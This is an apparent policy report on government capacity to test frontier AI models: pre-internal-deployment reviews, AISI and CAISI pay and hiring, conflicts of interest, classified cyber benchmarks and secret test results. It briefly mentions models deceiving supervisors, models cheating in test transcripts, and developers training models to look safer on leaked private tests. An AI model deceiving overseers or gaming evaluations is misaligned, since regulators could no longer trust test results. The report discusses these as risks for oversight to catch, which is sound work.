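Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers some unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment. It claims that certain kinds of misalignment, meaning that a model doesn't reliably act as intended, are more likely to cause catastrophic harm when the model is used inside the company than when customers use it. If that is right, a government worried about losing control of AI should test a model before the developer's staff start relying on it.

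An outside assessor can do at least some of this work. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined evidence inside the company to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. Newsroom America describes the conclusion as a possible doubling of the pace. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that sharing it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, so readers know the evidence exists but can't check METR's judgement against it.

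A government could set two triggers for testing besides release. Developers would notify it before they first used a much stronger model internally, and testers would examine each company's best model at fixed intervals. If they did this every three months, the time horizon would grow to about 1.8 times its previous length between checks at METR's rate. Regular checks would also spread out the testers' work. A developer might train the model further before releasing it, so testers would still have to repeat some tests at the end, but they would know from the earlier checks what to focus on.

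Fixed checks are better done by standing staff than through task orders, because testers who return every few months can notice what has changed. Under a voluntary system, these checks are also harder to arrange than release tests. A developer that wants to release a model on time has some reason to cooperate with a release test, but gains much less from telling a government about a model it plans to keep internal.

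### What to keep and what to buy

An agency can buy work that goes out of date slowly, but it needs its own people for work that changes with every model.

| Work | What makes it go out of date | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the hard steps in making a weapon | New science, usually over years | Laboratory, before models arrive |
| Measuring how well people do the tasks | Longer tasks | Firms on a framework |
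| Writing tasks and test software | High scores and leaked answers | Standing staff, with bought help |
| Drawing out a model's full ability | Each new model | Standing staff |
| Containing the model | Stronger models | Standing staff, perhaps in a laboratory's facility |
| Judging what the results mean | Each new model and each new test | Standing staff |

The weakest part of this case is the assumption that contractors would be too slow. A firm with a good contract and available staff could be faster than an institute with a long queue. Governments could check this by recording, for every test, when the developer offered access, when the access worked, when the first and last runs took place, and when the developer and the decision-maker each received the findings. For contracted work, they should also record when someone first asked for help, when the agency placed the order and when the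 supplier started.

The slowest cases would be more useful than the average, since a team that usually takes ten days but sometimes takes fifty can't promise to finish a review within 30 days. The records should also show how often findings arrived too late to affect a release, and how often testers had to drop or rewrite a test because models had become too capable for it. If framework firms started within two or three days and the agency could reproduce their results, it could safely buy more of the testing from them. If most of the delay came from developers taking weeks to provide working access, hiring more testers or contractors would do little to speed up testing.

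## Hiring and paying the experts

The people who can draw out a new model's full ability could also work for the company that built it, usually for much more money. In 2025 Anthropic advertised many of its American research jobs at more than $300,000 a year, not counting shares, while the ordinary US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200. AISI's highest advertised technical salary is £145,000.

A government can narrow this pay gap under any of the three models, because pay depends mainly on whether the employer has to follow civil service rules. Britain's nuclear regulator has its experts in-house but has some freedom to set their pay. AISI has negotiated exceptions to the usual rules. The American center can also use several exceptions, but has little money to spend on them.

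### What AISI pays

Because AISI is part of the civil service, it pays specialists a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which brings the total closer to what they could earn elsewhere. AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* explains that the allowance is part of normal pay and that staff can spend it as they like.

The allowance can be bigger than the base. An older advert, AISI's *Research Scientist*, offered £68,770 in base salary and £76,230 in allowance at the top level, making £145,000. The job was outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists. A newer advert, AISI's *Expression of Interest*, was online in August 2026 and gave these figures:

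| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The top base salary has risen by £5,835 since the older advert, but the allowance has fallen by the same amount. The maximum total pay is therefore still £145,000, which buys less after inflation.

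They do get a slightly better pension. AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary, or about £21,600 a year at the top level, which is £1,700 more than before. If the allowance also counted towards the pension, AISI would contribute about £42,000.

At AISI's top level, only about half the salary counts towards a pension, which weakens one of the civil service's main attractions. In 2021 the Institute for Government's *Pay reform for the senior civil service* found that a director earned half as much as a private-sector equivalent, but that the civil service's generous pension in effect removed about half of the pay gap between the two sectors.

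£145,000 is still a lot by government standards. In spring 2026 AISI offered £81,000 to £117,800 for running its recruitment, finance and security (*Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*). AISI's former parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), offered £174,000 for a more senior job overseeing AISI, AI regulation and a team of 500 (Civil Service World, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). Another £30,000 would take AISI's top specialists above that salary.

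AISI might find it easier to fund a pay rise than to get permission for one. DSIT planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. Even if AISI paid 100 specialists its top rate, their salaries and pensions would cost £16.7 million, or 28% of the £60 million. Paying each of them another £50,000 would add £5 million before employment taxes, or about 8% of the budget.

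AISI would have to cut something else to pay for the raise. It has about 250 staff to pay, and it also has to buy computing power and fund outside research. A fixed £60 million will also buy less each year. But losing an expert who is hard to replace could cost more than the raise.

In 2026 AISI advertised a £44,620 job working on pay and retention, which it called top priorities for its director and chief technology officer. The job involved developing "non-standard reward approaches".

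### Hiring without open competition

Civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition, which takes time. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says that hiring in the AI industry normally takes one week from application to starting work.

The commission can make exceptions when the civil service needs them. AISI asked for help in 2024, and DSIT argued that the team's work was urgent and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills. The commission tried out "class approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people for certain types of role without seeking separate approval for each exception. AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report on how it used the approvals. The commission later let AISI make more of these appointments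 and offered the same approach to other organisations.

This lets AISI hire quickly without giving managers complete freedom to appoint their friends. But the commission describes these exceptions as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period", so a team that relies on them has to keep replacing people.

AISI's own hiring process requires technical candidates to submit a CV and a statement, take one or two skills tests and attend two to four interviews. Some then need security vetting, which can take much longer than the interviews. An exception from open competition doesn't remove any of these steps.

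AISI says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. This matters a lot because experts in the field often work outside the country they were born in. But in one campaign for research scientists, AISI offered no visa sponsorship and limited applications mostly to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some Europeans.

AISI can offer some things that a developer can't. Its staff can examine unreleased models from several companies, while a researcher at OpenAI would have little chance of testing Anthropic's. AISI also advertises plenty of computing power, opportunities to publish, and freedom from pressure to build products. Some of these attractions depend on the companies' cooperation, so if September's 17-day loss of access had lasted longer, it could have hurt recruitment as well as testing.

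The offer has attracted more than 100 technical staff to AISI, including senior researchers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. AISI's careers page recently listed no open technical roles. That could mean it has filled its posts, or that a flat budget prevents it from hiring more people.

### The American pay cap

The law caps the pay of most American civil servants, however scarce their skills. In 2025 the cap was $195,200, which was also the top salary in the highest ordinary grade in Washington. IFP uses that salary as the midpoint for the US center's technical staff. At about $1.33 to the pound, it is almost the same as AISI's £145,000, but the San Francisco companies competing for American staff pay some of the highest salaries in the world.

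The center has several ways round the ordinary rules:

- NIST, its parent agency, can create senior scientific and technical posts above the ordinary scale. In 2025 these could pay up to $225,700.
- It can put jobs in the "excepted service", which is exempt from the usual competitive hiring process and which IFP says can also pay more.
- "Direct hire" powers let an agency skip some of the normal steps for comparing candidates when it has a severe shortage. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, recommends these powers along with retention bonuses.
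- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets it borrow people from universities, state governments, some nonprofits and federally funded research centers. It can't use the Act to borrow someone from an AI company.

None of these would match a $300,000 salary plus shares, but they would narrow the gap. Some people will accept a large pay cut for a few years of unusual and important work, and more will do so if the cut is smaller.

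The center can hire only US citizens, a rule NIST applies to all its employees, and this excludes many talented people at American AI companies. The center also normally expects staff to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. Because of the San Francisco office, local researchers don't have to move across the country, but it is also easy for them to return to an AI developer.

Special hiring powers can't help the center much while it has no jobs to fill. None of its six teams was hiring when NIST updated the center's careers page on 30 September 2026, though one still took researchers through a scheme run by the National Academies.

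### How many people $10 million can buy

Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science official, told Congress in July that CAISI needed more resources to attract experts who could easily earn more elsewhere. The center received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

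IFP estimates that a technical employee with a salary of $195,200 costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other running costs. At that rate, the $10 million appropriation would pay for at most 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing power or outside contracts.

A more realistic calculation includes those costs. IFP adds 10% for other overheads, then a further 10% of the total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. Each employee then costs about $454,000 (350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18), and $10 million pays for 22. The table applies the same calculation to other budgets.

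| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff at $350,000 | Staff with all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 appropriation | 28 | 22 |
| $15 million | 2026 funding, including part of a federal loan | 42 | 33 |
| $20 million | Bill in the House of Representatives | 57 | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's "limited" center | 74 | 57 |
| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | 77 | 59 |
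| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" center | 240 | 184 |
| $100 million | Estimate by the bill's sponsor | 285 | 220 |

These staff numbers are rough because IFP uses the same salary for an office manager and a senior scientist. They also include support staff, so the number of people who could test a model would be lower.

IFP's limited center would run basic evaluations and write basic standards, but would have little time to work with industry or other countries. The equipped version could do all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. The president's request for 2027 is close to the limited version, with an $11 million base and another $16 million for rapid tests of frontier models, work on Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. IFP points out that the administration prepared the request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

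Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the House bill, thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million a year. He proposed raising the bill's $20 million to that amount, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the center needed. The memo from the Federation of American Scientists suggests $67–155 million a year and 80 to 150 technical staff. At IFP's rates those staff would cost $36–68 million, so the rest presumably covers other costs, such as a very secure computing facility.

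By November 2026 the center was still getting $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP's equipped center would therefore cost about as much as AISI. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government's budget. The equipped budget is a better target, because testing a model doesn't cost ten times as much in a country with a budget ten times as large.

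### How nuclear regulators escaped the pay rules

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the US nuclear regulator hire people and set their pay outside the civil service laws when its work requires this. The regulator can pay scientists and engineers more than the normal rate for their level of responsibility, up to a ceiling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited this power from the Atomic Energy Commission.

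The NRC still had trouble hiring, so Congress added to its powers in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. If the chairman certifies a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need, the NRC can appoint exceptionally well-qualified people directly. It can also pay one-off bonuses.

It is hard to tell whether these powers reduced vacancies. Many experienced staff left the NRC in 2025, while the Trump administration was overhauling the agency. Better pay and faster hiring can attract staff, but they may still leave if they dislike how the government treats the agency.

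Britain had a similar shortage of nuclear inspectors in the 2000s. They worked for the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, part of the Health and Safety Executive, under civil service pay rules. Companies that ran nuclear sites wanted the same engineers and could pay them more. At the same time, the government was planning new reactors that inspectors would have to assess. A 2008 review led by Tim Stone, a government adviser, recommended giving the inspectorate more independence and flexibility, including over pay.

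The inspectorate became part of ONR in 2011, and ONR became a public corporation in 2014. It employs its own staff and has more freedom over their pay than an ordinary government department. In 2025/26 its staff, including those in finance and IT, cost an average of about £116,000 each.

ONR seems better placed than the old inspectorate, though this is weak evidence that pay freedom reduced vacancies. Its own staff recently did some work that it had planned to buy, but it still counts a lack of skills as a risk. A better test would be to compare the number of unfilled inspector posts before and after ONR gained pay freedom, allowing for the growth in its work.

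The AI pay gap is also harder to close. A nuclear inspector might earn somewhat more at EDF, but an AI researcher might double their salary and get shares. Turning AISI into a public corporation would let it offer more, but it would still need the money. A regulator could raise the money from developers, as ONR does from nuclear companies. Paying 100 specialists £300,000 each would cost £30 million a year before pensions and taxes.

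A separate technical body could have the same pay freedom if Parliament gave it its own legal status. It might also appeal more to researchers, many of whom would rather investigate how models behave than check whether a company has followed the rules. IRSN, for example, gave its experts plenty of research to do.

### Laboratories, contractors and borrowed staff

National laboratories have more freedom over pay and hiring than ordinary agencies, which helps most with chemists and weapons specialists. AI companies hire far fewer of them than machine-learning engineers, so a laboratory has a good chance of keeping them. But a laboratory's machine-learning engineers get the same tempting offers as AISI's, so contracting a laboratory wouldn't solve the shortage of those engineers.

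A private evaluator can pay its staff whatever its customers' fees will cover. It could employ a researcher on £300,000 and charge the government for their time, and no minister would have to defend paying a civil servant that salary. But the government would also pay the firm's overheads and profit, so avoiding that controversy could cost more than hiring the researcher directly.

DSIT's accounts suggest that temporary staff can be expensive, though they don't give separate figures for AISI. The department and its agencies spent £92 million on temporary staff in 2025/26, up from £36 million the year before (DSIT, 2026). Dividing the cost of all non-permanent staff by their average number gives about £366,000 per person, compared with £84,000 for permanent staff. The gap is so large that the costs may include people left out of the staff count, so the figure is a reason to check contractors'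 prices but not a reliable estimate of their pay.

Borrowing people can be cheaper than hiring them. A university or laboratory could lend AISI a researcher for a year. A developer could do the same and would probably agree to pay the salary, but the researcher would be testing models while planning to return to a company that sells them. A developer's employee could safely teach AISI's staff how to run large experiments, but shouldn't judge their employer's model or see a competitor's.

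Kratsios wants talented people to come to the center for "tours of duty". Fixed terms suit people who want to serve for a couple of years but not make a career in government. Regular turnover also brings in new knowledge, which is valuable when methods change so quickly.

The disadvantage of fixed terms is constant recruitment. If 100 specialists each stay for three years, the agency has to replace about 33 every year. If newcomers take six months to become fully useful, about 17 people are still learning at any time. An agency could reduce turnover by keeping a permanent core of senior testers and using fixed terms for the rest.

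### How many people leave

Neither AISI nor its American counterpart appears to publish a turnover rate for its technical staff. In 2025/26, 12.8% of staff left DSIT's core department, down from 13.6%. About half of them moved elsewhere in government, and the rest (6.3% of staff) left the civil service. The rate for AISI's technical specialists could easily be higher than the department's, since AI companies compete much harder for them than for the average DSIT official.

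AISI has lost some important people. Its careers page now describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer in September. The Cabinet Office said she did so because of personal circumstances, and that she would also take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. A young organisation can struggle when several of the people who built it step back, though these changes don't show that other employers are outbidding AISI for staff.

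The Institute for Government warned that higher salaries alone would probably do little to stop senior civil servants from changing jobs so often, and thought that changing promotion incentives would help more. AISI already lets specialists rise through five pay levels, so they can get a large raise without becoming policy officials. After the top level, they would have to move into management or leave.

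The American center has also lost staff, and had no permanent director in November. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. If the center has only the 22 to 28 staff that its appropriation can support, those three would be more than a tenth of them.

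### Moving between tester and developer

A tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it. They might play down a worrying result or accept a weak explanation, perhaps without realising why. Someone who has just left a developer may find it hard to criticise former colleagues, and would have a direct financial interest in the company if they kept their shares.

Departing testers also know what is in the government's private tests. Even a general description of the tests could help a developer train its next model to refuse those particular questions, which would make the model look safer than it was. The testers may also have seen rival companies' unreleased models.

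Britain's business appointment rules are supposed to prevent officials and their new employers from using inside knowledge unfairly. The government can impose conditions for up to two years on senior civil servants and up to one year on other officials. In 2025/26 DSIT received 33 applications to take new jobs. It approved all of them, 12 with conditions, and recorded no breaches.

This could mean that none of the jobs posed a serious problem, or that the department approved them too readily. The number of applications also looks small, given that a 6.3% departure rate implies roughly 230 people left the core department for jobs outside the civil service, retirement or other reasons. Staff work out with their manager whether they need to apply. An AI testing body could instead require an application from anyone who planned to join a developer whose model they had tested.

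The best argument for letting people move from developers into testing is that testers need current knowledge. Someone who recently worked at a developer knows how its engineers get the most out of a model and which safety claims they privately doubt. A government that barred such people from testing would avoid one conflict of interest but would be more likely to underestimate what models can do.

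Long bans on moving to a developer would also put people off joining the government, and few would accept one along with a pay cut. At METR's rate, the length of tasks models can do would grow about a hundredfold in two years, so a researcher kept out of the industry for that long would return with badly outdated skills.

A shorter, paid gap before specialists join a developer would be fairer. Six months at AISI's top rate costs £72,500 in salary, so if 13 specialists left for developers every year, AISI would pay about £940,000 a year, or 1.6% of its budget. AISI could use the gap to change any private tests that the departing specialists knew in detail.

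AISI could require recruits from AI companies to sell their shares in AI developers and bar them from working on their former employer's models for a year. The year-long bar might be difficult in a small team, particularly if the recruit was the only person who could run a certain test. AISI could then let the recruit help with the technical work but have someone else judge the results, much as ASNR separates its experts from the people preparing a decision. Contracts with laboratories and private evaluators would need similar rules, since the civil service's restrictions don't cover their staff.

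## Handling classified threat information

People who test AI models for a government may also need clearance to see classified information. Most tests don't involve any, but a few of the most important ones do. The rules that protect this information also limit who can check whether the testers did a good job.

### Why some tests need secrets

Suppose that published papers describe how to make a certain weapon in ten steps. Weapons experts may know that eight of the steps are easy and that almost everyone who fails does so at the other two. If a test weighted every step equally, a model that helped only with the easy steps would score 80%, while a much more dangerous model that helped only with the hard ones would score 20%. The test's designers need to know which two steps are hard to weight it properly, but that knowledge would also be very useful to someone trying to make the weapon.

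Cyber tests raise a similar problem. An intelligence agency may know which techniques foreign hackers use, which defences stop them and which software flaws nobody has fixed yet. It could use this knowledge to build a realistic test. Publishing the test would reveal the flaws and show the hackers how much the agency knew about their techniques.

Test results can be dangerous even when the test questions are harmless. If testers announce that a particular model got past a particular obstacle, they tell attackers which model to use and what to use it for.

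Secret tests also need a secure place to run, because testers have to enter the questions into the model. If the model runs on the developer's ordinary servers, the secrets leave the government's control. The developer can instead put a copy of the model on a classified system. The US center's May 2026 agreements allow tests in such settings, according to AI Law Wiki's *CAISI Agreements Expand to Google, Microsoft, xAI* (2026).

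The government then needs enough of the right chips. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had not budgeted enough in past years for facilities to house the newest chips. The Pentagon and the agencies ran their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud. Storing sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could also attract attackers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns.

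### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave three cabinet secretaries 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The treasury secretary shares the job with the defence secretary, who acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the homeland security secretary, who acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA breaks codes, spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, while CISA helps protect civilian networks.

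The secretaries must consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST. NIST therefore has only an advisory role, even though its center already had testing agreements with developers.

The secretaries must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order then says that the NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting others. Read strictly, that phrase could refer just to setting the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) takes the phrase to mean that the director decides which models meet the threshold.

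Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government early access and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next, which might include companies that run critical infrastructure. The order also tells agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get cyber defence tools, including covered models where appropriate.

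Accounts of the time limit differ. Under the order, the government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service describes a "window of 30 days", which makes the maximum sound like a fixed period. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) describes access "up to 30 days before release", without specifying who receives the model.

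The distinction matters because the public may get a model long after the trusted partners do. Anthropic, for example, first gave Mythos to a limited group of organisations. The 30 days could therefore end well before the public release, and the order doesn't specify whether the government keeps its access until then. It also sets no minimum period of access, so a developer could offer two days.

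The order does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Congress could still create one, and the administration can use other powers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A developer might reasonably worry that what it showed the government voluntarily would lead to a similar demand.

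### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with companies on 4 August, but the White House did not plan to publish it.

According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

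The government reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives a better idea of what the public will get. But such a late review can't prevent harm from the developer's internal use.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, though Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* on 5 August that the administration was considering adding them. The government can test such a model on its own after release, but by then nobody can take it back, so early access is especially valuable.

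Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to obtain the framework. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still hadn't published it. The government then gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, said the records revealed the framework only "very partly". The administration later declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

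Theresa Payton, a chief information officer in the George W. Bush administration, told Mitchell that the government could have both national security and transparency. That seems right for most of the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but doesn't require the government to hide the rest. A hacker would gain little from knowing which officials take part in a review or how long it lasts.

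Secrecy also makes the scheme less effective. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that much of the industry doesn't know which models the framework covers or what the thresholds are, so a small developer with a model unusually good at hacking might not realise that it should come forward.

### Why use an intelligence agency?

In May 2026 the administration was divided over whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should evaluate models. Commerce officials resisted a White House proposal to put an evaluation center inside the intelligence community, according to a Washington Post report cited in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be "insane" not to give the NSA access to the most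 capable hacking tools, but he wanted the Commerce Department to have a role too.

The NSA already has skilled hackers, security clearances and secure buildings. Its staff can use what they know about foreign hackers to write a test without asking anyone to declassify that information. If a new model gets past a common defence, they can start fixing military networks before other people get the model. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page cites the agency's knowledge of threats and its technical expertise as reasons for the centre. The centre also seeks partners in industry, universities and the national laboratories.

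But the NSA wants to use these models as well as test them. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". He didn't say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased one. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reports that the NSA was using a version of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and was evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

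This gives the NSA a conflict of interest. A model that is good at breaking into networks is dangerous in other people's hands but useful to a spy agency. The NSA might want to keep a weakness secret so that it could exploit it, whereas a civilian tester would want it fixed. The NSA also has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it uses. None of this shows that the NSA has distorted a test, but the Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it had to judge the safety of reactors it wanted built.

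### What outsiders can't check

Secret results are hard to check. In June, for example, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Defense One (2026) reports that The Economist's defence editor later said a US official had told him that Warner misunderstood, and that the work was part of an exercise to test the security of internal networks.

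Both accounts could be partly true, since a security exercise can involve breaking into real systems. The public can't tell how many systems the model entered, how much help it had or whether anyone had weakened the defences first. Warner receives classified briefings, so the episode suggests that briefing a few members of Congress isn't enough and that someone independent needs to read the results.

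The Trump administration's order is voluntary on paper, so Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) overstates it in arguing that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts, which companies can release products. But companies may not feel free to refuse a government that has already restricted one developer's model. Rocco, in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, published by an advocacy group, objects that the public can't tell what standards the companies have to meet.

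Civilian testers don't always publish their findings either. The US center has shared information about models' capabilities with the public, but a directive halted its publications in 2026, as Gizmodo reported in *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*.

The order's classified benchmark covers only cyber abilities. A model could be mediocre at hacking and still help someone make a biological weapon, or deceive the people supervising it. The leaked definition mentions national security risks more generally, but Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments. The AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* objects that the framework, as leaked, doesn't seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety.

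The US center can cover some of the other risks through its own agreements with developers. But the order provides no new money, so officials may have to take staff and computing power from other work to run the classified tests.

### Who could hold the secrets

An integrated regulator would need some cleared staff of its own. They could read the secret evidence and explain it to whoever makes the decision, provided that person also had clearance. The British institute's rules show how hard it can be to find such staff. AISI's *Careers* page lists three levels of vetting:

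| Level | UK residency usually required |
|---|---|
| Counter Terrorism Check | At least 2 recent years |
| Security Clearance | At least 2 recent years |
| Developed Vetting | At least 10 years |

Developed Vetting is the security clearance for people who regularly work with top secret material. A researcher who moved to London when AISI opened in November 2023 would usually have to wait until 2033 to qualify. Not every job at AISI requires vetting, but some of its best researchers may be unable to see the most sensitive evidence for years.

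AISI could reduce the problem by dividing the work. An uncleared expert could find the best way to elicit a model's abilities on a harmless stand-in task, and a cleared colleague could use the same method on the classified one. This would work less well if the model behaved strangely in the classified test, because the person most likely to understand why couldn't read the transcript. In the United States, clearance rules exclude fewer of the center's potential recruits, because it can hire only citizens anyway.

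An integrated regulator would also have to defend decisions based on secret evidence. If it refused to let a company release a model, the company would want to know why and might go to court. The regulator would need a way to show the evidence to a judge and to security-cleared people acting for the company. This is less of a problem for a body that only gives advice.

A separate technical body could keep a permanent link to the intelligence agencies and leave most secrets with them. AISI already works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. GCHQ could tell the testers which abilities to look for without explaining how it learned of the threat. That would protect its sources, but the testers would have to take some of its judgements on trust.

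A testing body's link to intelligence services can also make developers nervous. Developments Today's *NSA Access Raises Policy Questions* repeats a report that Britain's intelligence services have access to Mythos through AISI. The report gives little evidence, but developers would want to know whether a model they lent for safety testing could be used for intelligence work. A written agreement could set out who may use the model and for what.

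National laboratories are the best place to keep secrets about nuclear weapons, because their staff need that knowledge for their normal work. A laboratory could write the test questions, run them on its own classified system and tell the agency how the model did. The agency would still need someone with security clearance to check the laboratory's work. Laboratories have less of an advantage in cyber tests, since intelligence agencies know more about what foreign hackers are doing now.

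A government could assign tests to different organisations depending on the secrets involved, with weapons laboratories handling nuclear tests and an intelligence agency advising on cyber tests. A civilian body could combine the results, so that no laboratory or intelligence agency was the only one assessing a model's risks.

### The December 2026 cryptography findings

In the months before December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

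The public first heard from the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office, which said on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

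A day later, Britain's NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He wouldn't name the algorithms, and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

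Telling the security agencies first made sense because replacing cryptography takes years, and publishing the weaknesses would have given attackers a head start. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch to new cryptography, previously several years away, to the first half of 2027.

The British confirmation also shows that a second government can review a secret finding. But Whitehouse didn't explain how the NCSC had reached its conclusion, so outsiders can't tell how much it relied on the NSA. Mathematical findings are well suited to this kind of review, because a cleared cryptographer in Britain can check an argument as easily as one in America. A claim that a model *can't* do something would be harder to check, since the reviewers would have to judge whether the testers had tried hard enough.

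The partial disclosure also caused confusion. On 30 November Anthropic had published research describing a theoretical quantum attack on the newer, post-quantum standards. The NSA's warning two days later left it unclear whether the two were connected. Whitehouse had to explain that they weren't, and Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts were trying to calm people. The US agencies could have avoided some of the confusion by stating in one sentence that the discoveries were unrelated, which would have told attackers very little.

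In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) criticised NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, for saying very little. NIST's only statement by 4 December named no algorithms and gave no technical details. Soghoian also understood that the outside experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke out. Any cleared reviewers would face the same pressure to stay silent unless they had a safe way to disagree in public.

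### What can stay public

A government can keep a test's questions secret while publishing the rules for using it. NIST already keeps test data private in the civilian evaluation programme that Kelley describes. Jake Taylor, who was responsible for establishing the US centre, wants the government to create public, standardised testing tools, according to a court filing by Protect Democracy (2026).

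Applied to the whole process, the division might look like this:

| Part of the work | Public | Cleared people only |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Definitions, timetable and who decides | Any threshold that would reveal a secret |
| Threats | General types of harm | Hard steps in making weapons and hackers' techniques |
| Test | Software and sample tasks | Secret tasks and answers |
| Set-up | Time, computing power and tools allowed | Details of classified systems |
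| Results | Models tested and the overall finding | Transcripts and the obstacles a model overcame |
| Follow-up | Whether the developer made changes | Weaknesses nobody has fixed |

The government might have to delay publishing some results. For example, if a model crossed the threshold, officials could wait to announce it until the developer had improved its safeguards. They should set a date for reconsidering each delay, because an agency can nearly always find a reason to wait longer.

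Testers could also build a public version of each secret test, using similar but harmless tasks. Reviewers with security clearance would compare models' scores on both. If the scores rose and fell together, outside researchers could use the public test as a rough guide to performance on the secret one. If a model did much better on the secret test than expected from its public score, the reviewers could announce that the public test was no longer reliable, without explaining why.

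The reviewers should come from outside the agency that ran the test. They could include specialists from a national laboratory, an allied government or one of the research centers that the Federation of American Scientists has proposed as assessors. They would need to read the secret tasks, examine the transcripts and repeat some of the runs using their own elicitation methods.

Reviewers wouldn't have to read every transcript. If one in ten contains a serious problem, such as a model cheating or a tool failing, reviewers who read 30 chosen at random have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one of the problem transcripts (1 − 0.9³⁰), provided they recognise the problem. A much rarer problem would require a larger sample.

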